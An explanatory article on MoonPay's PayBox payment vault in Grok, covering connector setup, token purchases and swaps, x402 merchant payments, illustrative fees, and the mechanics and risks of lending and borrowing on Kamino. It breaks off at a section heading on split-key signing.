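# Grok's MoonPay integration for buying and lending crypto

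## What did Grok gain in August 2026, and who provides it?

On 31 August 2026, the payments company MoonPay made PayBox, the payment vault it runs for AI assistants, available in Grok. PayBox holds a person's cryptocurrency wallets and other credentials, and it carries out the transactions an assistant requests if that person's rules allow them. Grok is SpaceXAI's AI assistant, available at grok.com, in its own apps and inside the social network X.

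MoonPay's announcement, *PayBox Comes to Grok, Bringing Payments to More AI Conversations* (2026), gives four examples of what a user might ask Grok to do: buy $100 of PYUSD, a digital dollar, with ordinary money; exchange that PYUSD for another token, SOL; move funds from one network to another; or book a flight. Grok prepares the transaction, and the user approves it with a passkey, a login credential stored on a phone or computer and unlocked with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The trade publication The Paypers reported that users can also let Grok act without asking, within limits they have set.

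Grok users can buy or lend crypto through PayBox, a MoonPay product that neither X nor SpaceXAI runs. A user adds PayBox to Grok as a custom connector, a link to an outside service set up by pasting in a server address. The account, the wallet and the approval screen all belong to PayBox. MoonPay's *PayBox FAQs* describes it as a standalone product, open worldwide except in sanctioned countries, and customers do not need a MoonPay account to use it. Press coverage can give the impression that X has opened a crypto exchange. In *X's AI tool Grok now allows users to buy or lend crypto*, Grigera Naón (2026) told Fortune's readers that the era of buying crypto on social media had arrived, and placed PayBox inside "X's native chatbot". The misreading is natural because, as the same article notes, X's owner, Elon Musk, co-founded PayPal and has long wanted to expand the use of digital money.

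SpaceXAI's own documentation fits this. xAI's *Connectors*, last updated on 10 October 2026, describes built-in connectors that the company maintains, a catalog of ready-made ones for popular services, and custom ones. It names seven built-in connectors, including Gmail and Salesforce, and nine from the catalog, but not PayBox. The nine are only a selection, so PayBox's absence does not prove much by itself, but MoonPay's instructions also have users add it as a custom connector.

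That route was already open by 6 May, when SpaceXAI invited users, in xAI's *Connectors in web, iOS, and Android* (2026), to connect any server that follows the right standard. Judging by the documentation, MoonPay needed no special arrangement with SpaceXAI. The August news was perhaps mainly that MoonPay had decided to support an ability Grok had had since May. It is unclear whether the same server address would have worked in Grok a few weeks earlier.

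SpaceXAI is the AI company in Musk's group, and much of its documentation still uses its older name, xAI. In *MoonPay to launch universal AI shopping wallet for non-technical Claude and ChatGPT*, Roberts (2026) described MoonPay as a back-end payments firm that most consumers do not know, and thought this could slow PayBox's adoption against rivals with large customer bases, such as Robinhood and Visa. Most of MoonPay's clients are other companies, and it counted more than 1,700 of them when it launched PayBox (MoonPay, 2026). Earlier in the year it had bought Sodot, whose key-protection technology PayBox now uses.

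### Some terms for readers new to crypto

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, with no bank in charge. It records how much of each token belongs to each address, which is roughly an account number. PayBox works with the Solana and Ethereum blockchains.

Moving tokens out of an address requires signing the transfer with that address's private key, a very long secret number. The network checks that the signature is valid but can't check who made it, so anyone who can use the key controls the money. MoonPay warns PayBox users that wallet transactions are irreversible once sent to the network.

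A wallet is software that manages these keys, while the tokens themselves stay on the ledger. MoonPay describes PayBox's wallets as self-custodial, meaning that no company can move the assets without the user. It relies on threshold signing, which splits the key into shares so that no single holder can sign alone.

Stablecoins such as PYUSD and USDC are tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. SOL, Solana's native token, has no fixed target value. A user who asks Grok to swap $100 of PYUSD for SOL is therefore exchanging something that should still be worth $100 next week for something that might be worth $90 or $110. Solana also charges its transaction fees in SOL, so a newcomer who holds stablecoins but no SOL can find that their transactions fail.

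### Setting up PayBox in Grok

MoonPay's setup steps for Grok end with a PayBox sign-in, so it makes sense to open the PayBox account first. On its help page, *PayBox*, MoonPay tells new users to sign up, register a passkey and create or import a wallet before using the AI assistant, because the reverse order causes the most common setup problem. MoonPay wrote that advice for Claude and ChatGPT, and the page has no separate instructions for Grok, but the order presumably matters for Grok too. The same page describes payment cards as a future feature, although the August announcement lists cards among the things PayBox connects to Grok.

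The seven steps are:

1. Open the connectors page at grok.com.
2. Select New Connector.
3. Choose Custom.
4. Enter PayBox as the name.
5. Paste the address of PayBox's server into the Server URL field.
6. Select Add Connector.
7. Sign in to PayBox and authorise the connection.

The first six steps only tell Grok where to find PayBox. The seventh grants access through OAuth, a common standard that lets a user sign in at one service and permit another to act there without giving it the password. In the fifth step, the user should copy the address from MoonPay's own page, because Grok will try to connect to whatever server is at the address entered.

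Individual users can do all this themselves. On Grok's Business and Enterprise plans, a team administrator has to add the connector before members can link their own accounts, according to xAI's *Connector Management*.

Once connected, Grok "discovers" PayBox's tools. The term comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard behind custom connectors, in which a tool is one operation that a server can perform on request. Grok requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema specifying the inputs the tool needs. For a swap, these might be the token to sell, the token to buy and the amount. When the user types a request, the model picks the tool from this list whose description fits, fills in the inputs and sends the call to the server, which returns a result that Grok can report in the chat.

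Grok only chooses a tool and fills in its parameters. PayBox checks the call against the user's grant, its record of what that assistant may do. It then either executes the transaction or notifies the user and reports to Grok that approval is pending. Grok never receives the private key, but it can still fill in a parameter wrongly, and PayBox would receive the mistake as a well-formed request.

Claude's users have to switch PayBox on in each conversation where they want it. According to SpaceXAI's documentation, Grok makes a custom server's tools available in conversations just as it does for built-in connectors, and the documentation doesn't mention a switch for each chat.

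### Grok, Grok Bot and X

Less than three weeks before the PayBox announcement, SpaceXAI released Grok Bot, a second product alongside Grok. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Bot is live* (2026) dates the launch to 11 August. Grok is an assistant that a user talks to in a chat. According to xAI's *Grok Bot*, Grok Bot gives the user one or more named agents that work from a cloud computer with its own browser, files and command line, and keep working when the user's laptop is closed.

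SpaceXAI offers connectors to all Grok users, but Grok Bot began as a beta for subscribers to three plans, according to eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* (2026). Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* put the starting price at $120 a month.

PayBox can probably work in Grok Bot, but neither company has confirmed it. MoonPay's announcement covers only Grok. However, MoonPay's *How agent connections work in PayBox* describes the service as platform-neutral and open to any agent that can hold an access key and make secure web requests. Grok Bot also accepts custom connectors. xAI's *Use the computer and apps*, which SpaceXAI updated on 12 November 2026, explains how to add one by server address in the desktop app. The payment wallets it names are Link, X Money and Shop Pay.

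Two software vendors have published conflicting guidance on whether a PayBox connection made in Grok carries over to Grok Bot. In *How to Add MCP Servers to Grok Bot*, a guide for the integration company Composio, Joshi (2026) warned that Grok, Grok Bot and SpaceXAI's coding agent Grok Build each have their own setup, and that the steps for one do not work in another. Nowledge's *Grok Bot*, a help page for a tool that gives AI assistants a shared memory, tells users to check that the custom connector exists on Grok's connectors page and then enable it in the Bot's settings, which implies that the two products share connectors. Joshi's guide, dated 3 September, is partly out of date because it was written when Grok Bot had no form for pasting in a server address. SpaceXAI's own instructions do not settle the question. Connecting PayBox in Grok Bot would open it to every Bot on the account,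 which is broad access for an app that can move money.

There is less evidence that PayBox works in Grok inside the X app. SpaceXAI launched connectors on Grok's website and in its iOS and Android apps, and the launch post does not mention the version inside X. MoonPay's instructions start at grok.com. Solana Compass, a news site about the Solana blockchain, described PayBox as live in the assistant "embedded in X", but it was describing Grok, not reporting that anyone had used PayBox there. People who sign in to Grok and X with the same account may find the connector in both, but neither SpaceXAI nor MoonPay has said so.

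Grok also replies publicly, from its own account, when someone tags @grok in a post on X. Neither MoonPay nor SpaceXAI has published anything to suggest that PayBox works in those replies, and MoonPay describes a setup for one signed-in user's own conversations with Grok. The safest reading is that PayBox works on the Grok website, very likely works in Grok's own mobile apps, and is unconfirmed elsewhere.

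### MoonPay's earlier AI products

MoonPay reached Grok after six months of similar releases, and the early ones required considerably more of the user. On 24 February 2026, MoonPay (2026) introduced MoonPay Agents, which developers used through a command-line interface, by typing commands in a terminal. Once a person had verified their identity and funded a wallet, an AI agent could trade and transfer tokens from it.

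In May, MoonPay launched an app inside ChatGPT that anyone could use, but users couldn't complete a purchase there. When a user asked for a token, ChatGPT supplied a link to MoonPay's platform, where the user paid by card, digital wallet or bank transfer, according to EMARKETER's *MoonPay lands in ChatGPT’s App Store for crypto transactions*.

PayBox let users carry out every step of a transaction in the conversation except their approval. MoonPay launched it for Claude and ChatGPT on 29 July, a day later than Roberts had reported. Neeraj Prasad, the chief engineer of MoonPay Labs, had told Roberts that people without technical skills could get an AI agent to compare prices but not to buy anything, and that PayBox would make buying possible. Users connected it through a custom connector, as Grok users do now, and MoonPay promised to support more assistants soon.

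MoonPay added Kamino to PayBox on 27 August, according to *PayBox Adds Kamino, Bringing Onchain Lending to Claude and ChatGPT* (2026). Kamino is a Solana protocol through which users can lend tokens for interest or borrow against them. MoonPay's Grok integration followed four days later. None of the sample requests in MoonPay's Grok announcement involves lending, but Solana Compass reported that the Kamino feature extends to Grok, except for users in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia. Grigera Naón also mentioned Kamino in an account of the Grok launch.

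The latest reported change is to PayBox itself, not its link to Grok. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *Solana Names Five Projects in MoonPay PayBox Plugin Update* (2026) reported that an update brings the Solana projects Jupiter, Sunrise, Collector Crypt, Kamino and Phoenix to AI agents, without singling out any assistant. Since Grok gets its list of tools from PayBox's server, MoonPay can presumably add such services for Grok users without SpaceXAI changing anything.

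## What can users buy, swap and pay for?

MoonPay has announced five kinds of transaction for PayBox: buying crypto with ordinary money (an onramp), exchanging one token for another (a swap), moving value between blockchains (a bridge), using other blockchain services such as lending, and paying merchants. The blockchain functions are further along than the merchant payments, as MoonPay said in an explainer on AI payments written shortly before PayBox came to Grok. It warned that anyone expecting to shop the whole internet would be disappointed for "a few more quarters". A blockchain exchange is a program that accepts valid instructions from software or a person, but an ordinary shop has to change its checkout before it can accept them from software.

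MoonPay has announced more functions than its instructions cover. According to its help page, once PayBox has signed a wallet transaction, the assistant receives a signature or a transaction hash (a reference number for finding the transaction on the blockchain). But the page does not explain how to make a purchase, a swap or a bridge. Neither Grigera Naón's article nor The Block's *MoonPay launches PayBox, an AI payment vault for ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes a completed one, so the evidence that most of these functions work comes from MoonPay itself.

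### Supported networks

When MoonPay launched PayBox in July, it listed Solana, Ethereum and six networks that run the same kind of programs as Ethereum: Hyperliquid, Tempo, Base, Robinhood Chain, Arbitrum and Polygon. It also promised to add more networks. The same token can exist on several networks, as with PYUSD, which MoonPay sells on both Ethereum and Solana. Users need to know which network their tokens are on, because they have to bridge them before using them on another.

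Bitcoin is missing from the list, and MoonPay confirms in its explainer that PayBox does not support it, so a user can't ask Grok to send bitcoin to an address on the Bitcoin network. Some other networks carry tokens that track bitcoin's price, but those are different assets, and the explainer doesn't cover them. MoonPay names networks but not tokens in its announcements, so users have to check whether PayBox can handle a particular token.

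Grigera Naón also mentions a MoonPay platform that covers more than 200 networks. That is a separate service for businesses and institutions.

### Buying crypto

MoonPay's sample request for an onramp is "onramp $100 into PYUSD". This gives Grok an amount and a token, but the order also needs a network and a receiving wallet, so Grok must infer these or ask. MoonPay then takes the payment and delivers the tokens to the user's PayBox wallet.

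PayBox doesn't require a MoonPay account, but users who buy crypto with a card go through MoonPay's identity verification once. Users can send in crypto from an existing wallet instead of buying it. Roberts also reported that users could fund PayBox from a bank account, which MoonPay's launch announcement doesn't mention.

More than one company in the MoonPay group may be involved. MoonPay's *Terms of Use*, which covers PayBox, names a group company called Launchpad as the provider and excludes products from Launchpad's affiliates. Card purchases may therefore fall under a different contract from the vault that receives the tokens.

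### Swapping tokens

The sample request for a swap is "swap $100 of PYUSD to SOL". Grok prepares the order, PayBox signs it, and an exchange program on the blockchain carries it out. MoonPay did not name the exchange in its Grok announcement.

Accounts of the July launch differ on whether swaps worked from the start. MoonPay's release includes the PYUSD swap among its sample requests but lists the ability to "route swaps" as a future feature. The Block reported that MoonPay's Neeraj Prasad expected to add token swaps within a month. Both accounts could be right if simple swaps worked at launch and routing meant something more, such as searching several exchanges for the best price.

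On 8 September, MoonPay's *PayBox Adds Sunrise, Bringing Staking, Swapping, and Liquidity Access* (2026) announced a trading plugin for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. Sunrise, a Wormhole Labs product, brings tokens from other networks to Solana and makes them available on several exchanges there, including Jupiter and Raydium. Users can tell Grok to buy or sell a supported token, or to set a target price for it. An approved order goes through only if the market reaches the right price and someone is willing to take the other side of the trade. The announcement's title also mentions staking, which usually means locking up tokens to help run a network in return for rewards, but its text does not describe how a user would do that.

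### Bridging and other blockchain services

MoonPay gives "bridge funds to Robinhood Chain" as a sample request. A bridge typically locks or destroys tokens on one network and releases or creates the same amount on another. The sample request includes only the destination, so Grok also has to specify the token, the amount and the starting network. Sunrise uses Wormhole's technology to bring tokens to Solana, but MoonPay has not named the bridge that would carry funds to Robinhood Chain. Users who move funds to a new network will generally need some of the token it uses for fees, as with SOL on Solana.

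Beyond these basics, MoonPay adds services one plugin at a time, and it has sometimes suggested requests before announcing a plugin to handle them. In July, it suggested that users ask their assistant to "maximize yield using Aave", a lending protocol. A month later, it introduced Kamino as PayBox's first plugin for lending and earning interest. PayBox may already have been able to reach Aave in some more general way, but Kamino is the lending service with an announced integration. In July, MoonPay also listed as a future feature trading in perpetual futures, which are bets on a token's price with no expiry date. EconoTimes did not explain what an assistant can do with each of the five Solana projects in November's update.

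### What a $100 purchase might cost

Suppose a new user follows MoonPay's own example by buying $100 of PYUSD with a card and then swapping it for SOL. MoonPay has not published separate prices for PayBox, so the sums here are illustrative and use its prices for other services.

After passing the identity check, the user pays MoonPay's purchase fee. MoonPay's *Pricing Disclosure*, which covers its European company, lists a fee of up to 4.5% for card purchases, with a minimum of €3.99 on small orders. An older MoonPay fee page lists a minimum of $3.99 and states that fees may differ when people use MoonPay through another company's site or app. A partner that refers the customer can add its own fee, typically up to 2%, and there is also a network fee for sending the tokens to the wallet.

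The PayBox fee could also be much lower than 4.5%. MoonPay's *MoonAgents*, a page for another of its AI products, advertises stablecoin purchases with no fee. MoonPay does not appear to have extended that offer to PayBox, but users can check the quote to see what they will pay.

The exchange rate hardly matters in this first step because MoonPay's European company uses a base price of exactly $1 for dollar stablecoins. The price the customer sees can still include a markup, which MoonPay calls a spread.

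The rate matters more in the swap because the price of SOL moves constantly. When MoonPay itself handles a swap, the amount on screen is an estimate, and MoonPay fixes the final price when it receives the tokens. On a blockchain exchange, the price depends on the market when the transaction executes. Either way, the user approves the swap before knowing exactly how much they will receive. Swaps on these exchanges normally fail if the user would receive less than a set minimum, but MoonPay has not said what minimum PayBox sets.

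For the swap fee, a reasonable stand-in is the 0.8% that MoonPay charges for trades on Solana exchanges through its own app. If SOL costs $125, the sums are:

| Step | Illustrative amount |
|---|---|
| Card charge for 100 PYUSD, with a 4.5% fee | $104.50 |
| Swap fee at 0.8% | 0.80 PYUSD |
| SOL received at the quoted price of $125 | 0.7936 SOL |
| SOL received if the price rises 1% before the swap executes | 0.7857 SOL |
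| Solana's network fee for the swap | 0.0001 SOL, or about one cent |

At the quoted price, the user pays $104.50 for SOL worth $99.20, so fees take about 5%. If the price rises 1% before the swap executes, the user receives roughly a dollar's worth less SOL.

The network fee is tiny, but a user who has bought only PYUSD has no SOL to pay it with. A newcomer would therefore need some SOL before using PayBox to swap for SOL. Buying a few dollars' worth by card could trigger the $3.99 minimum fee again. Buying SOL directly by card, if PayBox offers it, would probably be simpler and cheaper than buying the stablecoin first. If the PYUSD arrives on Ethereum, the user also has to move it across a bridge before a Solana exchange can swap it.

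In its explainer, MoonPay recommends a first test of $50 in a stablecoin. This is a sensible way to limit losses, but the minimum fee, if it applies, would be about 8% of that amount. MoonPay also says in the explainer that PayBox shows users the fees before they approve. However, the help page's list of what appears on the approval screen includes the amount, network and destination, but not fees or an exchange rate.

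### Can Grok spend from a stored card?

Users probably can't pay with stored cards yet. MoonPay has contradicted itself about this since the day it launched PayBox. Its July release described cards that users could store in the vault, so that an assistant could pay with them without seeing the number. The Block reported the same, and MoonPay's Grok announcement in August also included cards. But MoonPay's FAQs on launch day listed card support as "coming in Phase 2". According to its help page on 27 November, cards were still coming in a future release, and users could store only wallets and "secrets", such as passwords, for now.

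The help pages are the better guide. They describe what customers will find after signing in, and a company has little reason to understate its product there. But MoonPay does not keep the main page fully up to date. In late November, three months after the launch, the page still lacked instructions for Grok, so MoonPay might also have released card storage to some users without correcting it.

Users can already buy crypto with a card. MoonPay charges the card and sends crypto to the wallet, and Grok can then spend only that crypto. Storing a card in the vault would let Grok pay a shop from the card itself. According to MoonPay, Grok would receive a payment token or a one-time virtual card, which PayBox could restrict to one merchant and one amount. The payment would run through Visa's system for purchases by AI agents. MoonPay also offers the MoonAgents Card, a virtual Mastercard for spending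 stablecoins, as part of its separate MoonAgents product.

Until stored cards arrive, a user who tells Grok "book my flight" presumably needs enough stablecoins in the wallet to pay for it.

### Paying merchants through x402

PayBox pays merchants through x402, an open standard for payments by software. The crypto exchange Coinbase announced x402 in May 2025, according to Grigera Naón. The name comes from code 402, "Payment Required", one of the numbered replies a web server can send. The web's designers reserved the code, but it went almost unused for about thirty years.

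Suppose Grok is booking a table through a service that charges a $5 deposit. Grok requests the booking, and the server responds with code 402 and the price. If the user's rules allow it, PayBox signs a $5 payment from the user's wallet. Grok then repeats the request with the signed payment attached, and the server checks the payment and confirms the table.

Fireblocks' *x402 Agent*, another company's software for making such payments, follows this sequence. Its agent only signs the payment and does not submit a transaction to the blockchain itself, so it pays no network fee. PayBox may work the same way, but MoonPay has not described it in that much detail.

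The Block named three services that PayBox could reach at launch: AgentRes.dev for restaurant reservations, Purch.xyz for shopping and BRIJ.fi for flights. Roberts also named Brij for flights, but wrote that users could pay the booking platform Resy and shop on Amazon. The two accounts are consistent if AgentRes.dev and Purch.xyz are intermediaries that accept the x402 payment and then place the booking with Resy or the order with Amazon. If so, Amazon and Resy would not need to support x402, and the user would rely on the intermediary to pass the order on.

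The Linux Foundation now governs the x402 standard, and more than 20 organisations back it, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Shopify. Their support does not mean that every shop using their services accepts x402 payments. Any business can adopt the standard without asking MoonPay, so PayBox can pay merchants that MoonPay has no relationship with and may never have checked for honesty. The x402 exchange shows that the user has paid, but it does not guarantee that the restaurant will keep the table.

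Merchant requests also leave more decisions to Grok than swaps do. "Swap $100 of PYUSD to SOL" specifies the amount and both tokens, while "book my flight" leaves out the airline, the price and the baggage allowance. In an example from MoonPay's explainer, a user asks for a good ramen restaurant and tells the assistant to pay whatever deposit the restaurant requires. The assistant chooses the restaurant and finds out the deposit amount, and the user may not learn either until the approval request appears.

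## How do lending and borrowing work?

When a user asks Grok to lend $500 of USDC, the tokens go into a shared pool on Kamino, not to Grok, MoonPay or any particular person. PayBox only signs the transaction that deposits them. Other Kamino users borrow from the pool and pay interest, most of which goes to the people who supplied the tokens. According to Solana Compass (2026), these are the same lending pools that Kamino's other customers use, and the user reaches them through a conversation.

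### Availability in Grok

The claim that Grok users can lend comes from the press. MoonPay announced the Kamino plugin only for Claude and ChatGPT, and its Grok announcement does not mention the plugin. Solana Compass included both deposits and loans, while Grigera Naón mentioned only that PayBox users "will also be able to" earn interest on USDC. Neither article describes anyone lending through Grok.

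Grok users can probably use Kamino, because PayBox's server supplies Grok's tools and MoonPay would have had to deliberately withhold Kamino from them. Users can check by asking Grok which Kamino tools it has.

People in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia can use PayBox but not its Kamino feature, so a user in Texas could ask Grok to swap tokens but not to lend them. The Paypers reported that availability may also vary by product, country and token.

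### Supplying tokens and earning interest

Kamino runs several separate markets, each with its own pool for each token. USDC in the Main Market therefore goes to different borrowers, against different collateral, than USDC in the market for JLP, a token tied to the exchange Jupiter. Kamino also offers vaults, in which a manager spreads deposits over several pools. MoonPay's sample request, "lend $500 USDC on Kamino", does not specify a pool or vault, and MoonPay has not said which one PayBox would use. The choice affects the interest and the risk, so it's worth asking Grok which one it is before approving.

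A user who deposits directly receives kTokens, which represent a share of the pool. The number of kTokens stays the same, but each one can be redeemed for slightly more USDC as borrowers pay interest, according to Kamino's documentation. The user doesn't have to collect or reinvest anything.

The usual formula for a lender's return is:

supply rate = borrowing rate × share of the pool lent out × (1 − protocol's cut)

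Suppose borrowers pay 8% a year, they have borrowed 80% of the pool, and the protocol keeps 10% of the interest. The supply rate is 8% × 0.8 × 0.9 = 5.76%, or $28.80 a year on $500 if the rate stays constant. Lenders earn a lower rate than borrowers pay mainly because only 80% of the pool earns interest, which is shared among all the lenders.

Kamino's actual cut is a little higher. Kamino's *How interest rates work* lists a cut of 15% of the interest on USDC in the Main Market, 20% on USDC in two other markets, and 11% on SOL in the Main Market. At 15%, the return in the example falls to 5.44%. Kamino charges no fees for deposits or withdrawals, and MoonPay's announcement does not mention a MoonPay fee.

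Recent rates have been well below the example. Blockworks Advisory's *Q2 2026 Quarterly Report* (2026), a client-funded report on Kamino, gives averages across its stablecoin pools:

| Period | Borrowers paid | Lenders earned | Yearly interest on $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026, average | 5.41% | 3.62% | $18.10 |
| End of June 2026 | 4.52% | 2.38% | $11.90 |

A user who buys the USDC by card might take some time to earn back the fee in interest. At the 4.5% card fee used earlier for illustration, the fee on $500 of USDC is $22.50, or nearly two years of interest at the end-of-June rate.

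The rate lenders earn changes with demand for loans. Eco's *Kamino Lending*, an explainer from a company that moves stablecoins between blockchains, says some of this demand comes from traders who borrow USDC against their SOL to buy more SOL. They borrow more when SOL is rising, which raises the rate. The rate Grok quotes on the day of the deposit may therefore change during the year.

### Withdrawing

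To withdraw, the user redeems the kTokens for USDC. This works only if the pool has enough unborrowed USDC. Kamino aims to have 80% to 90% of a stablecoin pool lent out. If $90 million of a $100 million pool were on loan, lenders could withdraw at most $10 million in total until someone repaid a loan or made a new deposit.

Kamino protects that reserve by raising interest rates steeply as the reserve shrinks. In one example from its documentation, borrowers pay 5% when 80% of the pool is lent out and 150% when 95% is lent out, with the rate rising linearly in between. At 85%, borrowers would pay about 53% and lenders would earn about 38%. These rates give borrowers a strong reason to repay and attract new lenders.

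Nobody can withdraw from a pool that is 100% lent out, as Kamino acknowledges in its documentation. Kamino's *How interest rates work* therefore goes too far when it describes the idle money as a guarantee that lenders can leave at any time. High rates may not help in a crash, when borrowers are short of money. An attacker could also borrow everything in a pool and pay the interest just to lock the lenders in. Kamino limits how much users can borrow in a day, partly for this reason.

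Pools came under this kind of pressure in April 2026, after a theft of tokens from another crypto project, KelpDAO. Parameter (2026) reported that Solana's lending pools had almost nothing left to lend and that rates at Kamino had passed 8%. Its figures are rough, since it described one rival pool as 99% used but gave amounts that work out at 81%. But Blockworks Advisory also found that April's withdrawals temporarily raised borrowing rates and the share of Kamino's pools on loan. Lenders who need their money on a particular date may therefore have to wait longer than planned.

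### Borrowing against collateral

Borrowing lets someone who owns SOL get dollars without selling it. The user deposits the SOL as collateral and takes USDC from the pool. Kamino doesn't check the borrower's identity or income, and it has no way to pursue someone who doesn't pay, so the collateral must always be worth more than the loan. A variable-rate loan has no due date, and the borrower can repay it at any time.

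Two limits apply to the debt as a percentage of the collateral's value. The first caps how much the user can borrow. The second, higher limit is the liquidation threshold. If the percentage passes this threshold, other people can repay part of the debt and take collateral in exchange. Kamino's example for SOL has a borrowing limit of 75% and a liquidation threshold of 80%, but actual limits depend on the market and the token.

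Suppose a user deposits 10 SOL at $120 each, worth $1,200, and borrows $600 of USDC. The debt is 50% of the collateral's value. If the liquidation threshold is 75%, the loan reaches it when the collateral is worth $600 ÷ 0.75 = $800, or $80 per SOL, which is a third below the starting price.

This margin depends heavily on how much the user borrows, and it shrinks as interest adds to the debt:

| Debt against 10 SOL | Liquidation threshold | Liquidation price per SOL | Fall from $120 |
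|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | 75% | $80.00 | 33.3% |
| $648 (the same loan after a year at 8%) | 75% | $86.40 | 28.0% |
| $600 | 80% | $75.00 | 37.5% |
| $900 (the most Kamino's example limits allow) | 80% | $112.50 | 6.25% |

The last row shows the most dangerous loan. On 5 and 6 February 2026, SOL fell from $92 to $76. After a drop of that size, the $600 loan would have stayed below its liquidation threshold, but the $900 loan would have gone far past it. MoonPay's sample loan request, "borrow against my SOL", doesn't give an amount. If Grok fills in the amount, it also determines how close to liquidation the loan starts.

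Borrowing a token riskier than USDC reduces the margin further. Kamino multiplies the debt by a "borrow factor" when it checks the limits. The factor is 1 for USDC, but in Kamino's example it is 2 for BONK, a much more volatile token, so the user can borrow only half as much.

### Liquidation

Anyone can liquidate a loan that has crossed its threshold, and in practice bots do it. The bot repays part of the debt with its operator's money and takes collateral of the same value, plus a bonus. Kamino warns that there is no grace period and that the bots run continuously. According to Eco, a bot on Solana can detect and liquidate a loan in less than a second.

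Suppose SOL falls to just under $80 in the $600 example, and a bot repays a fifth of the debt for a 5% bonus. The bot pays $120 and takes about 1.58 SOL, worth $126. The user keeps the $600 they borrowed and now owes $480 against 8.42 SOL. The debt is about 71% of the collateral's value, below the threshold, so liquidation stops unless the price falls again. The direct cost to the user is $6, but they have also in effect sold 1.58 SOL at a low price and will not benefit from that SOL if the price recovers.

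Published figures conflict on how much of a position can be liquidated at a time. Kamino's guide for borrowers gives a limit of 10% of the position, as does Blockworks Advisory for the second quarter. Kamino's guide for market managers gives a default of 25% of the debt. Eco, using September figures, cites Kamino's documentation for a limit of 20%, which rises to the whole debt once the debt exceeds about 95% of the collateral's value. Kamino may have changed the limit over the summer, and managers can set it differently in each market.

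The guides also give different minimums for the liquidation bonus, which the borrower pays as a penalty. The guide for borrowers describes a penalty that starts at 0.1% and rises to 10% if nobody liquidates the loan promptly. The guide for managers suggests a minimum of 3% to 5% for SOL, and the bonus grows as the debt rises relative to the collateral. The penalty may therefore start above 0.1%.

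According to the managers' guide, each market sets a minimum debt. If a PayBox user owes less than that, a bot can liquidate the entire loan at once, because liquidating tiny amounts in stages is not worth the trouble. The guide does not state the usual minimum, so someone testing the feature with $50 can't assume that liquidation would be gradual.

Liquidation is common when prices fall sharply. During the two days in February, Kamino counted 55,649 liquidations affecting 30,030 wallets. Liquidators took $19.36 million of collateral, an average of about $645 per wallet, so many borrowers were probably ordinary users with modest loans.

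### Does Grok keep watch on a loan?

Neither MoonPay nor SpaceXAI has said that Grok monitors a Kamino loan after opening it. MoonPay's description ends when "the position opens", and Solana Compass describes users managing loans through conversation. Borrowers should assume that Grok checks a loan only when they ask it to.

Even if Grok noticed a problem at 3 a.m., a user who approves every transaction would have to wake up and use their passkey before Grok could repay any of the loan. Autonomous mode would remove that step, but it doesn't make Grok check the price of SOL.

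The borrower therefore needs some other warning, such as a price alert from an ordinary app. For the loan with a liquidation price of $80, an alert at $100 would leave some time to respond. Keeping spare USDC in the wallet also helps, because it costs less to restore the margin by repaying debt than by adding collateral. If SOL is at $90, for example, the borrower can bring the debt back to 50% of the collateral's value by repaying $150 or by adding $300 of SOL. Kamino can also sell part of the collateral and repay the loan with the proceeds in one transaction, but MoonPay has not said whether PayBox offers this.

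A fixed-rate loan can be liquidated even if the collateral hasn't lost value. Kamino's documentation describes fixed-rate loans that end on a set date. If the borrower hasn't repaid or renewed the loan by about six hours after that date, bots can liquidate it however much collateral there is. MoonPay hasn't said whether PayBox offers fixed-rate loans, so a borrower would need to check which kind Grok has prepared.

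### What lenders can lose

Unlike bank deposits, Kamino deposits have no government insurance. Kamino has no general insurance fund either, although the managers of some vaults put up their own money to absorb losses first.

If bots can't sell a borrower's collateral for enough to cover the debt, the lenders in that pool share the shortfall. Kamino gives the example of a $10 million pool with $500,000 of unpaid debt, in which each lender loses 5%. Someone who supplied $500 would lose $25, or about two years of interest at the end-of-June rate.

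Faulty prices can cause this. Kamino gets collateral prices from outside data feeds called oracles. If a feed's price is too high, someone can borrow more than their collateral is worth and abandon it. Attackers drained about $5.8 million from Loopscale, another Solana lender, by manipulating a price feed, according to Digital Money Box's *Solana’s Loopscale Suspends Lending After $5.8M Exploit* (2025). Loopscale then stopped withdrawals while it investigated. A price that is too low hurts borrowers, because bots may liquidate healthy loans. Kamino combines several feeds to reduce these risks, and market managers can switch off liquidations when prices look wrong.

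A flaw in Kamino's software could also let an attacker take tokens directly. Kamino reports that 20 security reviews by six outside firms found no critical vulnerabilities, and it publishes the reports. It also offers researchers up to $1.5 million for finding a serious bug because, it says, audits catch bugs only at specific points in time, while the code and the markets keep changing.

Lenders can also lose money if the stablecoin falls below $1. If USDC fell to 90 cents, the pool would still owe a lender the same number of tokens, but 500 of them would be worth $450 instead of $500. USDC briefly fell below 90 cents in March 2023, after a bank that held some of its reserves failed.

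### Kamino's size and record

Kamino is the largest lending protocol on Solana. Blockworks Advisory put its deposits at $2.29 billion and its outstanding loans at $940 million at the end of June 2026. Deposits had fallen 21% in three months, mostly because users withdrew money. In late August, Solana Compass gave its size as about $1.3 billion, using figures from the data site DefiLlama. Most of the difference is probably because the second figure subtracts loans from deposits, which would have given $1.35 billion in June.

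Kamino says its lenders have lost nothing to unpaid loans since it began operating in November 2023, and Blockworks Advisory reports the same. That is a good record, and it covers several sharp falls in the price of SOL. However, liquidated borrowers lost money to penalties in each of those falls.

The record is also weaker evidence about newer kinds of collateral. In April 2026, attackers used stolen tokens from Kelp as collateral at Aave, whose pools work in much the same way, and borrowed about $190 million that they had no reason to repay. NYDIG traced the size of the loss to a vote three months earlier that had let users borrow $93 for every $100 of that token. Kamino has also been adding new collateral quickly. In May it opened a market for USDe, a dollar token from the company Ethena, and by the end of June that market held almost a quarter of Kamino's deposits. Because Kamino keeps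 its markets separate, a failure in the USDe market should not affect someone who has supplied USDC directly to the Main Market, but it could affect someone whose vault lends in both.

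## Who controls the keys and the money?

PayBox uses threshold signing for the transactions Grok requests, so in normal use nobody has to assemble the wallet's whole private key. Grok identifies itself to PayBox with a separate client key, which MoonPay tells users to treat like a password. A thief with the client key could send requests in Grok's name, within the permissions the user granted, but would not have a share of the wallet's private key.

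### Signing with a split key

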